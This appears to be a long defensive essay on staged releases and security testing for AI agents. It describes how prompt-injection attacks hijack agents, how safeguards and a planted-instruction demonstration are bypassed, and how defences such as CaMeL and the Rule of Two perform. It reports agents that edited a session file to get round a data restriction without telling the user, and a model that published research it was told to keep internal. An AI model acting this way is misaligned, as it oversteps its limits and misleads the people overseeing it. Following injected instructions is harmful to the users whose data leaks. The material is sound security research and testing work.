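Microsoft has published figures on how well staged releases work for random faults. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that monitors updates to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where engineers were starting more than 300 rollouts a day. Each update passes through a test environment, canary regions and pilot regions before full production. The system collects data on crashes, reboots, failed requests and performance from across the cloud. When faults rise, it uses their timing and location to work out which current update best explains the increase, and stops that update if the damage looks serious.

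Gandalf runs two checks. A fast one covers the hour before and after each update, when most catastrophic faults appear, and a slower one covers 30 days. In one case, machines crashed between 24 and 72 hours after an update to networking software. Gandalf traced the crashes to that update although many others were under way in the same clusters.

Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software that hosts customers' virtual machines. Its precision was 92.4%, and it blocked 99.2% of the suspicious updates before they reached production. Li and colleagues report a recall of 100%, meaning no bad update of this type caused a major outage.

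For updates to the services that manage those machines, they report a precision of 94.9% and a recall of 99.8% across more than 1,200 deployments. The second figure does not fit the usual definition of recall. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, of which two were false, and it missed two real problems. Taking the number of deployments as 1,200, these counts give

$$\text{recall} = \frac{37}{37 + 2} \approx 95\%, \qquad \text{share of approved updates that were sound} = \frac{1{,}159}{1{,}161} \approx 99.8\%.$$

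The reported 99.8% therefore seems to be the share of approvals that were correct. That share would have been about 97% even if Gandalf had approved every deployment, because only 39 had a real problem. A recall of 95% is still very good.

Microsoft could estimate recall because a bad update that gets past Gandalf usually causes problems that someone notices. A missed hijack may cause no visible problems. If a company defined recall as the absence of known major incidents, a hijack detector that had never caught anything could also score 100%.

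In one of Gandalf's two misses, the logs were incomplete. In the other, the faulty component reported a generic timeout instead of a specific error. Hijacks create the same difficulties. Gandalf also discounts faults that appeared before an update, since the update probably didn't cause them. This is sensible, but it would also discount hijacks that had worked equally well against the previous version.

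Skipping the stages can cause widespread damage. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that more than eight million devices crashed, although CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of Falcon went first to its own staff and then to early adopters. The faulty update was a smaller file of detection rules, which did not go through those stages. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of the same machines first, about 80,000 would have crashed, and engineers could have stopped the update before it reached the rest.

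But earlier successful releases had given CrowdStrike false confidence. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to rules that could refer to 21 pieces of information when Falcon supplied only 20. Four sets of rules released in March and April accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon never tried to read it. One of the July rules required a particular value for the 21st, and the computers crashed when Falcon tried to read it. CrowdStrike had cited the earlier releases as one reason it trusted the new rules.

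Sending the March and April rules to more customers would not have revealed the fault, because none of those rules could trigger it. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files, along with tests that require a particular value in every field. A staged release would have limited the July crashes, but such a test could have found the fault months earlier without crashing any customer's computer.

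### The xz backdoor

The CrowdStrike fault was an accident, but a pre-release stage has also caught a planted attack. In February 2024, an attacker using the name Jia Tan hid a backdoor in xz, a compression library used by many Linux systems. The attacker had contributed diligently to the project for more than two years and had become one of its maintainers. On some systems, the program that handles remote logins loads this library, and there the backdoor would have let the attacker run any command without logging in.

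According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the backdoor entered Debian's "unstable" version, where Debian tries out new software, on February 26. Andres Freund, a developer of the PostgreSQL database, discovered it on March 28. By then it had reached few Linux distributions, and mostly their pre-release versions. The limited release therefore exposed a sophisticated attack within 31 days, before most users received it.

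Posting as andresfreund (2024), in *A backdoor in xz*, Freund explained that he noticed the effects of the xz backdoor while running speed tests. He wanted the computer to be otherwise idle, but the login program was using a surprising amount of processor time on attempts that failed immediately. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, also reported that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, but contrary to the popular story, he had not noticed this delay while logging in.

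Freund wrote that the discovery "required a lot of coincidences". In an interview on the podcast Oxide and Friends (2024), he said the machine was directly exposed to the internet, where such login attempts are routine. He had also seen strange memory errors in PostgreSQL tests a few weeks earlier, and was not sure he would have investigated without them.

Freund could find the backdoor partly because it was active before the attacker used it. Whenever the login program started, the hidden code ran a slow search of the computer's memory for the function it needed to replace. Ordinary users and random bots triggered this search. An agent that is vulnerable to injection has no extra code to run, so it behaves normally until someone sends it an attack.

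The slowdown was also easy to measure. The login normally took about 0.3 seconds, and the backdoor more than doubled that. If an agent normally takes one to three minutes on a task, nobody will notice the extra second it takes to forward a document. Freund could also use a debugger on his own machine to examine the software that contained the backdoor. Users of a hosted agent can't inspect the vendor's model or servers this way.

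Jia Tan also had less freedom to wait than someone who writes injections, who can skip the pilot and send a working injection after the general release. New versions of a library normally reach stable Linux distributions through pre-release ones, so Jia Tan had to get into the pre-release distributions first. Jia Tan faced a deadline as well, because on February 29 a developer proposed a change that would apparently have stopped the login program from loading xz. Jia Tan pressed Fedora and Ubuntu to adopt the new version, and an apparent accomplice did the same with Debian.

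The pre-release stage also helped the attacker. When testers reported memory errors in early March, Jia Tan published a misleading fix, altered the backdoor to remove the errors, and released a new version. Attackers who can see a product's bug reports can use its pilot to improve their attacks.

Some attacks on agents resemble the xz backdoor. The postmark-mcp server copied every email to its developer, so everyone who used the malicious version triggered the theft, and a careful user could have found the extra recipient. A pilot has a fair chance of catching such an attack. A secret trigger planted in a language model's training data would be much harder to notice, because a poisoned model does the same amount of calculation for each word as a clean one.

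### Flaws that researchers found in new agents

Outside researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack agents soon after their release. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* describes a flaw in Comet, Perplexity's browser. The security company Tracebit found one in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) describes an attack on Antigravity, Google's agent programming environment, and PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes one on Anthropic's agent for office work. In July 2026, TechRadar reported two flaws that Manifold Security had found in Claude in Chrome.

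| Agent | Found by | Date | Release stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Tracebit | Reported June 27, 2025 | Public, two days after launch |
| Comet | Brave | July 25, 2025 | Early access for top-tier subscribers and invited users |
| Antigravity | Mindgard | November 2025 | Public, within 24 hours of launch |
| Claude Cowork | PromptArmor | January 14, 2026 | Research preview for Max subscribers, two days after launch |
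| Claude in Chrome | Manifold Security | Reported May 21, 2026 | Beta, about three months before general release |

Outsiders who examined the products made all five discoveries, and none of the published accounts describes the vendor's telemetry as contributing. Brave, which makes a rival browser, found the Comet flaw while comparing Comet with its own assistant. In Gemini CLI, an attacker could hide the harmful action from the user's screen. Victims could not easily check afterwards either, because the local logs seemed to contain only what the user had typed, without the agent's replies or tool calls.

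These cases may understate how well telemetry works. A vendor that catches an attack through its own monitoring may fix the problem without telling anyone, whereas researchers usually publish. Most of the researchers in these cases also sell security products and benefit from the publicity, but their findings are easier to check than a vendor's private records. For example, The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the then-current version of Claude in Chrome and confirmed both of the flaws Manifold reported.

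The discoveries also count in favour of limited releases. Researchers can examine a finished product much more easily once they have access, and a preview can give them access while few people are at risk. A researcher who hijacks the agent also reports it, so the vendor does not have to recognise the hijack in ordinary data. But a lack of reports is hard to interpret because the vendor rarely knows how many people tried. A little-known agent might go through a whole pilot without any serious researcher examining it.

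Researchers find some flaws so quickly that vendors may not be able to find them before attackers do. Tracebit reported the Gemini CLI flaw two days after the tool's launch, and several other people independently found at least part of it before Google released a fix. If several researchers can find a flaw within a month, a criminal probably can too.

Finding some flaws early does not mean that none remain. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025), published seven days after Antigravity's launch, described a different attack demonstrated by PromptArmor, in which hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent steal passwords and code. In April 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Pillar Security had found another flaw, which Google had already patched, that allowed attackers to bypass the product's strictest security setting.

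Finding a flaw also doesn't mean that the vendor will fix it before admitting more users. Before Claude Cowork existed, another researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported a weakness in Anthropic's chat product. Anthropic acknowledged the report but had not fixed the weakness when Cowork inherited it. Google first rated Tracebit's report low severity, raised the rating almost four weeks later, and released a fix 28 days after the report, on July 25.

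Perplexity responded faster and issued a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. A test on August 13 suggested that a later fix had worked. After publishing the details on August 20, Brave found that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack.

Manifold reported flaws in Claude for Chrome that let another browser extension give Claude tasks the user had not requested. Anthropic acknowledged the report within a day, but the flaws were still present eight versions later, and The Hacker News found no patch as of July 14. IANS Research's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026) connects the flaws to Anthropic's fix for an earlier weakness, so even a successful fix can need a new test.

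The danger also depended on the user's settings. One of the flaws had a severity score of 7.7 out of 10 under the default settings, which required the user to approve the false task. The score rose to 9.6 if the user let Claude act without asking. A pilot in which most users approve each action would therefore understate the danger.

### How much harm a small stage prevents

A small stage limits the number of accounts an attacker can reach while the stage lasts. It protects later users only if someone discovers the weakness and the maker fixes it in time. Let $L_S$ be the expected loss during the stage and $L_R$ the expected loss after the general release if the weakness remains. Let $d$ be the probability that someone discovers the weakness during the stage, now including outside researchers, and $r$ the probability that the maker then fixes it before the general release. The expected total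 loss from a vulnerable agent is

$$L = L_S + (1 - d\,r)\,L_R.$$

Suppose the weakness would cost an average of $1 per user, with 1,000 users in the pilot and 10 million after it. The expected loss during the pilot is $1,000, whether or not the weakness is then fixed, but the expected total rises to about $10 million if it remains in the wider release.

| Chance of discovery | Chance of a fix in time | Expected total loss |
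|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100% | $501,000 |
| 95% | 50% | $5,251,000 |
| 1% | 100% | $9,901,000 |

A crash that affects many ordinary users fits the first row, provided the maker holds the release until it has a fix. A weakness that nobody attacks or investigates during the pilot is closer to the last row, where the pilot prevents only about 1% of the later loss. The formula assumes nothing else about the agent changes, but a slow release also gives the maker time to improve its defences for other reasons, as Anthropic did between the first pilot of Claude in Chrome and its general release. The delay can therefore protect later users even if the pilot reveals nothing.

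A staged rollout also limits harm less than its number of users suggests, because an agent can expose the data of people who never joined the rollout. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the stolen file was a loan document with financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. If an estate agent in a pilot keeps files on 200 clients, one hijack of their AI agent could affect all 200.

Stopping a release does not undo the harm already done. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the computers that had already crashed. The company said about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by July 29, ten days later.

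Leaked information may be impossible to recover. During OpenAI's limited internal use, the long-running model published research results it had been told to share only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew them, but others had already copied the method, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest cited it. Releasing a training method did not seriously hurt anyone, but withdrawal would have been just as ineffective if the model had published a customer's medical records.

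An attacker may also leave malicious code on the user's computer. Mindgard found that code planted through the Antigravity flaw could run every time the program started, even after a complete uninstall and reinstall. Going back to an earlier version would not have been enough to fix a computer that was already infected, because someone would also have had to find and delete the code.

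## Making a release stage a real test against attackers

In most cases where a limited release revealed a vulnerability to attack, someone had been looking for it. A company can pay people to attack the agent while the stage is open, rather than hope that capable outsiders will do so, and can plant attacks to check its own monitoring. Both measures raise $d$, the chance that a vulnerable agent shows a visible failure.

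### Paying for attacks

Hiring attackers brings $p_{\text{arrive}}$ close to 1. The value of the test then depends on $p_{\text{succeed}}$, the chance that these attackers break a vulnerable agent, and weak attackers often fail to.

The easiest method is to replay a fixed set of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed that passing such a test is weak evidence of security. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's rules). The published attack success rates for most of them were near zero. When the team chose and tuned its attacks for each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

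In each round of an automated attack, a program writes several texts, tries them on the defended agent, scores the results, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. Fixed attacks beat this defence as little as 1% of the time, while the automated search beat it more than 95% of the time. One winning text presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the agent treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

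The measured attack success rate depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. In one test by *AutoDojo* (2026), PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, blocked every fixed attack, but 28% got through when a language model rewrote them on a small budget. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% against the same classifier by also showing the attacker the classifier's confidence score after each try. The set-ups differed in other ways, so the three figures are not strictly comparable. The gap is smaller when averaged over many defences. On one small open model, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that the best fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive ones 41.8%.

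Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences with limited information. On the subset of scenarios used to compare the two methods, people collectively broke 100% and the automated search broke 69%. These results counter the objection that criminals can't see a classifier's confidence score and don't have a large research budget.

Automated attackers have since improved. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that human competitions are close to finding no more successful attacks against the best models. Their attacker is a swarm of 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents share notes and a leaderboard of the most promising texts, and together they get up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. The table shows how many scenarios they broke.

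| Model running the attack | Tries allowed | Against Kimi K3 | Against Gemini 3.8 Flash | Against Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 150 | 91 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 95 | 66 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 99 | 90 | 34 |

A company that had tested Gemini 4 Argon only with the weaker attacker would have seen a perfect score, but the model failed in a third of scenarios against a stronger attacker with more tries. The team switched off the filters that normally surround Gemini, so these are not hijack rates for a finished product. The attacker's goal was also a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, which a model may resist less than it would an obvious theft.

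Since the number of tries matters so much, a red team should report a curve instead of a single rate. If every try had the same independent chance $s$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries would be

$$1 - (1-s)^k.$$

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 working as a coding agent. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. With $s$ at 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten tries and 99% for a hundred. The measured success rate rises more slowly because some targets are much harder than others. This is less reassuring when attackers can choose their targets, since they will pick the easy ones.

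A bounty brings in attackers whom the company would not have thought to hire. It can pay less than a thief could earn after the general release, because it also attracts researchers who would not have attacked the product for profit. Participants report their successes to get paid, which also raises $p_{\text{notice}}$. The prizes can be modest. The hidden-instruction competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe had a prize pool of $40,000, or about 15 cents per attempt and less than $5 per success. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results, so a bounty with thousands of entrants may still be a weak test if none of them is very skilled.

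That competition used simulated jobs and gave attackers more information than a stranger would have, including the whole conversation up to the point of attack. A bounty on the real product avoids these differences. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week public bounty, organised by Gray Swan and sponsored by several AI companies, for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. During a pilot, participants should attack accounts the company has set up for them, because a successful attack on a real user's inbox would expose that person's email.

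Even a well-funded test attack can miss the method that a criminal later finds. As Nasr and colleagues put it, the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### Planting attacks to test the monitoring

Paid attackers know when they have succeeded, so the company can't tell from their reports whether it would have noticed the attacks on its own. To find out, it can plant harmless attacks in live traffic and count how many its monitoring detects. The people who review alarms should not know which attacks are planted.

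Suppose the company plants 200 attacks and its monitoring flags 180. The estimated catch rate $\hat{p}$ is 90%. Wilson's formula, a standard way to put an interval around a proportion, gives

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $n$ is 200 and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is about 85% to 93%. The company can now put a number on what silence means for attacks of this kind. If its monitoring catches each one independently 90% of the time, it will miss two in a row only 1% of the time.

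The planted attacks have to resemble hijacks, because $p_{\text{notice}}$ is the chance of recognising a hijack. An agent may ignore a known injection, so the company can have the agents in some test accounts carry out the planted instruction deliberately. The instruction must be harmless, and the scenarios that Kurakin and colleagues built suggest how to write one. In their example, a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the injected text gets it to record a blood-pressure reading. In a live test, the equivalent might be sending an email with a marker phrase to an address the company owns. But a harmless action may look less suspicious than a theft, which would make the measured catch rate too low. Crude wording in the planted text could make it too high.

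The 90% does not carry over to unknown attacks, because the company planted only kinds of attack it already knew about. The interval accounts only for chance in which of those attacks the monitoring caught, so planting 2,000 and catching 1,800 would narrow it to about 89–91% without making the figure more relevant to a new method. Familiar injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against the defences that Choi and colleagues tested, but attacks of a new kind succeeded up to 50% of the time, which a company that planted only familiar attacks would not have discovered.

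If monitoring flags only one unfamiliar attack in ten, it has about a 5% chance of missing 28 in a row. The company can reduce this problem by asking people who have never seen its detectors to write some of the planted attacks, and by reporting a separate catch rate for each kind. It should also get users' consent before planting anything in their sessions, because an agent that stops to warn about a fake attack interrupts their work.

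### What a quiet stage is worth after these changes

This table compares a passive pilot with one that the company attacks, for an agent that has a 50% chance of being vulnerable. All the inputs are assumptions.

| | Passive stage | Stage under active attack |
|---|---|---|
| $p_{\text{arrive}}$ | 60% | 100% |
| $p_{\text{succeed}}$ | 50% | 95% |
| $p_{\text{notice}}$ | 20% | 90% |
| $d$ | 6% | 85.5% |
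| Chance that the agent is vulnerable after a quiet stage | 48% | 13% |

In the passive stage, a vulnerable agent has a 30% chance of suffering a successful attack, and there is a 20% chance that someone notices a successful attack. If no one reports one, the odds that the agent is vulnerable fall only from 1 to 0.94, a probability of about 48%, so the company has learned almost nothing. If no one reports one under active attack, the odds fall to 0.145, a probability of about 13%. This second figure assumes a 90% chance that a successful attack is noticed and reported, because automated graders may miss one and bounty hunters may keep one to themselves.

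The result depends heavily on how good the attackers are. If the red team would break only 10% of vulnerable agents, $d$ falls to 9% and the final probability is again about 48%, so hiring a weak red team is barely better than waiting. The result also depends on the starting probability. If the company has good reason to think that 90% of such agents are vulnerable, a quiet passive stage leaves the probability at 89%, and a quiet active one leaves it at 57%. A second red team as good as the first would lower the original 13% to about 2%, but only if the two teams' chances of failing were independent, and teams that use the same tools tend to miss the same things.

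An active stage will usually expose failures, since every model in the large public competitions failed against at least some attacks. The company then has to repair the agent and bring in new attackers, because the repairs to KataGo stopped the old attack but failed against new ones. It also has to decide how much damage it can accept from the attacks that will still succeed.

### Widening permissions as well as numbers

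Companies usually widen a release by adding users. They can instead give many users a weak version of the agent and add powers one at a time. If $h$ is the average harm from a hijack, the expected harm in a stage is

$$n \times e \times s \times h,$$

where $n$, $e$ and $s$ are the number of sessions, the exposure rate and the attack success rate. Limiting users keeps $n$ small, while limiting permissions keeps $h$ small. For an email assistant, the steps might look like this:

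| What the assistant may do | What a hijack could do | What to attack before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Read and summarise | Mislead the user, or leak data if the display loads outside content | Drafts that contain private data or false statements |
| Draft replies for the user to send | Hide something harmful in a draft | Sending without approval, using accounts set up for the test |
| Send to people the user already writes to | Spread a scam among contacts, or leak data to them | Sending to strangers and attaching files |
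| Send anything to anyone | Send private files to the attacker | Every later change to tools or permissions |

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, recommends an "expansion gate". Before expanding an agent's reach, a company should write down how the agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions, and which sensitive actions need approval. OpenAI also advises a new review whenever a connected tool changes, because an update may let a read-only tool change data.

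The first step can still be dangerous, as EchoLeak showed in a product that was only answering a question. OpenAI similarly points out that if an agent drafts messages to customers, requiring approval to send them does not prevent a leak by another permitted route.

A weak agent also attracts fewer criminals, because there is less to steal. A million sessions without incident on an assistant that only drafts email are therefore poor evidence about one that sends it. The company has to run its paid attacks with the next set of permissions switched on. It can also record the actions that ordinary users' agents attempt but aren't permitted to take. If an assistant repeatedly tries to email a stranger, the company is warned before it lets the assistant send email.

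The main drawback is that users wait longer for the features that make the agent useful. OpenAI warns that controls that interfere with legitimate work can push people towards tools with less oversight.

### The Rule of Two

Some permissions are much more dangerous in combination. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for designers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

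- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An email assistant that reads messages from untrusted senders, has access to private data and can email anyone can be led by an attacker's message to search the inbox and send out what it finds. Removing any one of these three properties prevents this attack. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or need a person's approval to email anyone who isn't a trusted recipient.

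The rule is most limiting in products like this one, where each property is part of the appeal. An assistant that ignores strangers can't deal with a new customer. Asking the user for approval keeps all three properties but works only if the user pays attention, and Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly. Meta also says that some valuable uses, such as agents that work in the background, will be hard to fit into the rule. The rule is meant to prevent only the worst results of an injection, so an agent that reads the web and has no private data can still be made to give its user a false answer.

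An agent can change its pair of properties during a session if the change is one-way. For instance, it might research a question on the open web and then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. Any text an attacker injected is still in its context, but the agent can no longer send the files out.

### Separating the plan from what the agent reads

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, lets an agent keep more of its powers by separating control from data. Control here means the choice and order of actions. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe it, the design works as follows:

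1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the outside text. It writes a short program that fixes which actions the agent may take.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and does jobs such as summarising it.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every piece of data with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy and allows or blocks the call.

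Suppose the user asks for a summary of the day's email, and one message tells the assistant to forward the user's passport number. The second model might obey and put nonsense in the summary, but it has no email tool, and the program contains no step that sends anything. If the user had asked the assistant to send a file to the address in a colleague's message, the program would contain such a step, and an attacker might try to change the address. The labels guard against this by showing that the address came from an email, so the policy can block that step or ask the user.

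Narisetty and colleagues cite the original results, in which the agent completed 77% of the simulated tasks in AgentDojo with CaMeL and 84% without it. With CaMeL, none of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. But it made the models process about 2.8 times as much text, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

The protection can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, the second coordinated the work, and the third sent messages. The coordinating agent put text from the database into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as if a user had written it. A line planted in the database could therefore add a step to the third agent's plan, and that agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

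Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. They tested five models on a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran it separately, and zero with the separate channels. On another set of professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Adding the separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Better models seem to be better at planning before they have read anything, so the drop in completion rate may keep shrinking.

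These were fixed attacks, and one model scored zero without any protection. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for designs like CaMeL also comes from fixed attacks, and that kind of evidence did not hold up for the 12 earlier defences. There is some reason to expect these designs to do better, because an attacker has to get a harmful action past a fixed rule, and clever wording doesn't change the rule. *AutoDojo* found that defences of this type did hold up better against its adaptive attacks. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about the agent's privileges. It reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with the defence in mind did no better, at 2.6%. The test covered only one small model and one hand-written attack, so the result isn't conclusive.

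### Taking a choice away from the agent

A company can also remove a dangerous choice from the agent's tools. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) studied this using hotel-management software, where many hotels, called "tenants", keep their records in one database. Tenants should not see one another's data, but an employee may have access to several hotels, and an agent acting for them has the same access.

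In the experiment, the user had access to three hotels and was working on one. The conventional tool let the agent name a hotel, and the server checked that the user had access to it. When the user made a plausible request for another hotel's figures, agents requested them in 26 of 41 trials, and the server supplied them every time. The check worked as designed, but it only covered the user's access, not whether the agent should have made the request. When an instruction was hidden in a guest's record instead, one model fetched another hotel's data in 9 of 18 trials, and the other models never did.

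The team then removed the hotel from the tool's inputs, so that the server took it from the session. In 56 trials with the plausible request, no agent got another hotel's data through the tool. But in 12 of them, the agent got around this by using its command-line access to replace or edit the file that specified which hotel was in use. None of the 12 mentioned this in its answer to the user. The team's first detector caught only five, because it looked for a new file and the other seven had edited the existing one.

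The real product keeps this setting in a cryptographically signed credential, and its server rejected every altered credential the team tried. A company that tested only the tool in this experiment would have recorded 56 successes out of 56, which shows why a limit has to cover everything the agent can reach.

The team also tried leaving the hotel as an input and telling the agent never to fetch another hotel's data. The instruction worked in all 33 trials with the plausible request, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 10%, and a new model might behave differently.

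Isolation also has drawbacks. The plausible request was an ordinary one, and a manager who really wants to compare two hotels would find the restricted agent less useful. The permission check can also slow the database. One version of the check took 57 times as long as another that let the database use its index, and opening a new connection for each request added about 0.6 seconds on the team's network.

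### Testing and responding after the general release

A test result shows how one version of the agent fared against the attackers of the time. When its newer models stopped failing an evaluation, Anthropic had to retire it and find stronger attacks. Dziemian and colleagues similarly planned to update their public competition every quarter with new scenarios and current models. A company can rerun its own attacks whenever it changes the model, a tool or a permission.

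A release stage also needs a way to respond quickly to attacks that the tests missed. When staff find a new attack, they first stop the affected agents and withdraw their access. They then write variations of the attack, train or adjust a filter to recognise them, and search old records for other victims. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent and withdrawing its access are separate jobs, because a stopped agent may already have passed a valid credential to another service. It recommends practising both before giving agents broad autonomy.

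None of this can start until somebody notices the attack. Let $m$ be the chance that someone notices any one hijack, $\lambda$ the number of hijacks a day, and $T$ the number of days from the first discovery to a working fix. If the chances are independent, the expected number of hijacks before the fix is about

$$\frac{1}{m} + \lambda T.$$

The browsing agent in the earlier example, on general release, had about 40 hijacks a day. Suppose a fix takes three days. If someone notices one hijack in five, the expected total is $5 + 120 = 125$ hijacks, and a faster fix is the best way to reduce it. If someone notices one in 10,000, the first discovery takes about 250 days and the expected total is 10,120. Cutting the response from three days to one would then prevent only 80 of those hijacks.

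Bounties and red teams also help here, since a researcher can discover an attack before any criminal uses it. Rapid response works best against attacks that many people copy, because an attacker who writes a new injection for each victim may finish before the filter is ready.

### Is stopping 99% of attacks good enough?

Willison argues in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* that in security, "a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless". An attacker will look for the 1% that works, and one success is enough to steal private data. If each try independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker needs 69 tries for an even chance of at least one success.

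Willison was responding to a Google post about automated tests for Gemini. Google agreed that no single defence would solve the problem, and proposed combining these tests with monitoring, imperfect filters and ordinary security engineering. The argument for combining them is that each layer makes a successful attack harder. If the model follows 5% of injections, a filter misses 10% of those, and a check on the agent's actions misses 10% of the remainder, one attack in 2,000 succeeds.

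That multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently, but attackers look for texts that get past all of them at once. Nasr and colleagues combined several detectors and still got past them. They nevertheless considered detectors worth having because detectors block unsophisticated attacks.

Layers help more if a failed attempt costs the attacker something. Suppose each try succeeds with probability $s$, and the company detects and permanently blocks the attacker after a failed try with probability $g$. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

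$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,g}.$$

With $s$ at 1% and $g$ at 50%, this is about 2%. If $g$ is zero, the attacker eventually succeeds. That is nearly the situation of a criminal who can open a new email account after every block or practise on a private copy of the agent. Willison doubted that filters of this kind would be enough to release such systems responsibly.

Results from Kurakin and colleagues partly support both sides. In 150 tries, none of the weaker attacking models broke more than about 3% of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, so robustness does make attacks much harder for anyone without the best tools. But the strongest attacking model broke 13%, and criminals will soon have access to equally strong models if AI keeps getting cheaper at its recent pace.

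The acceptable rate also depends on what a hijacked agent can do. If 1% of 1,000 attempts succeed, attackers get about ten misleading summaries from an agent that can only write summaries, but commit about ten thefts through one that can move money without approval. Few companies could defend releasing the second agent at that rate.
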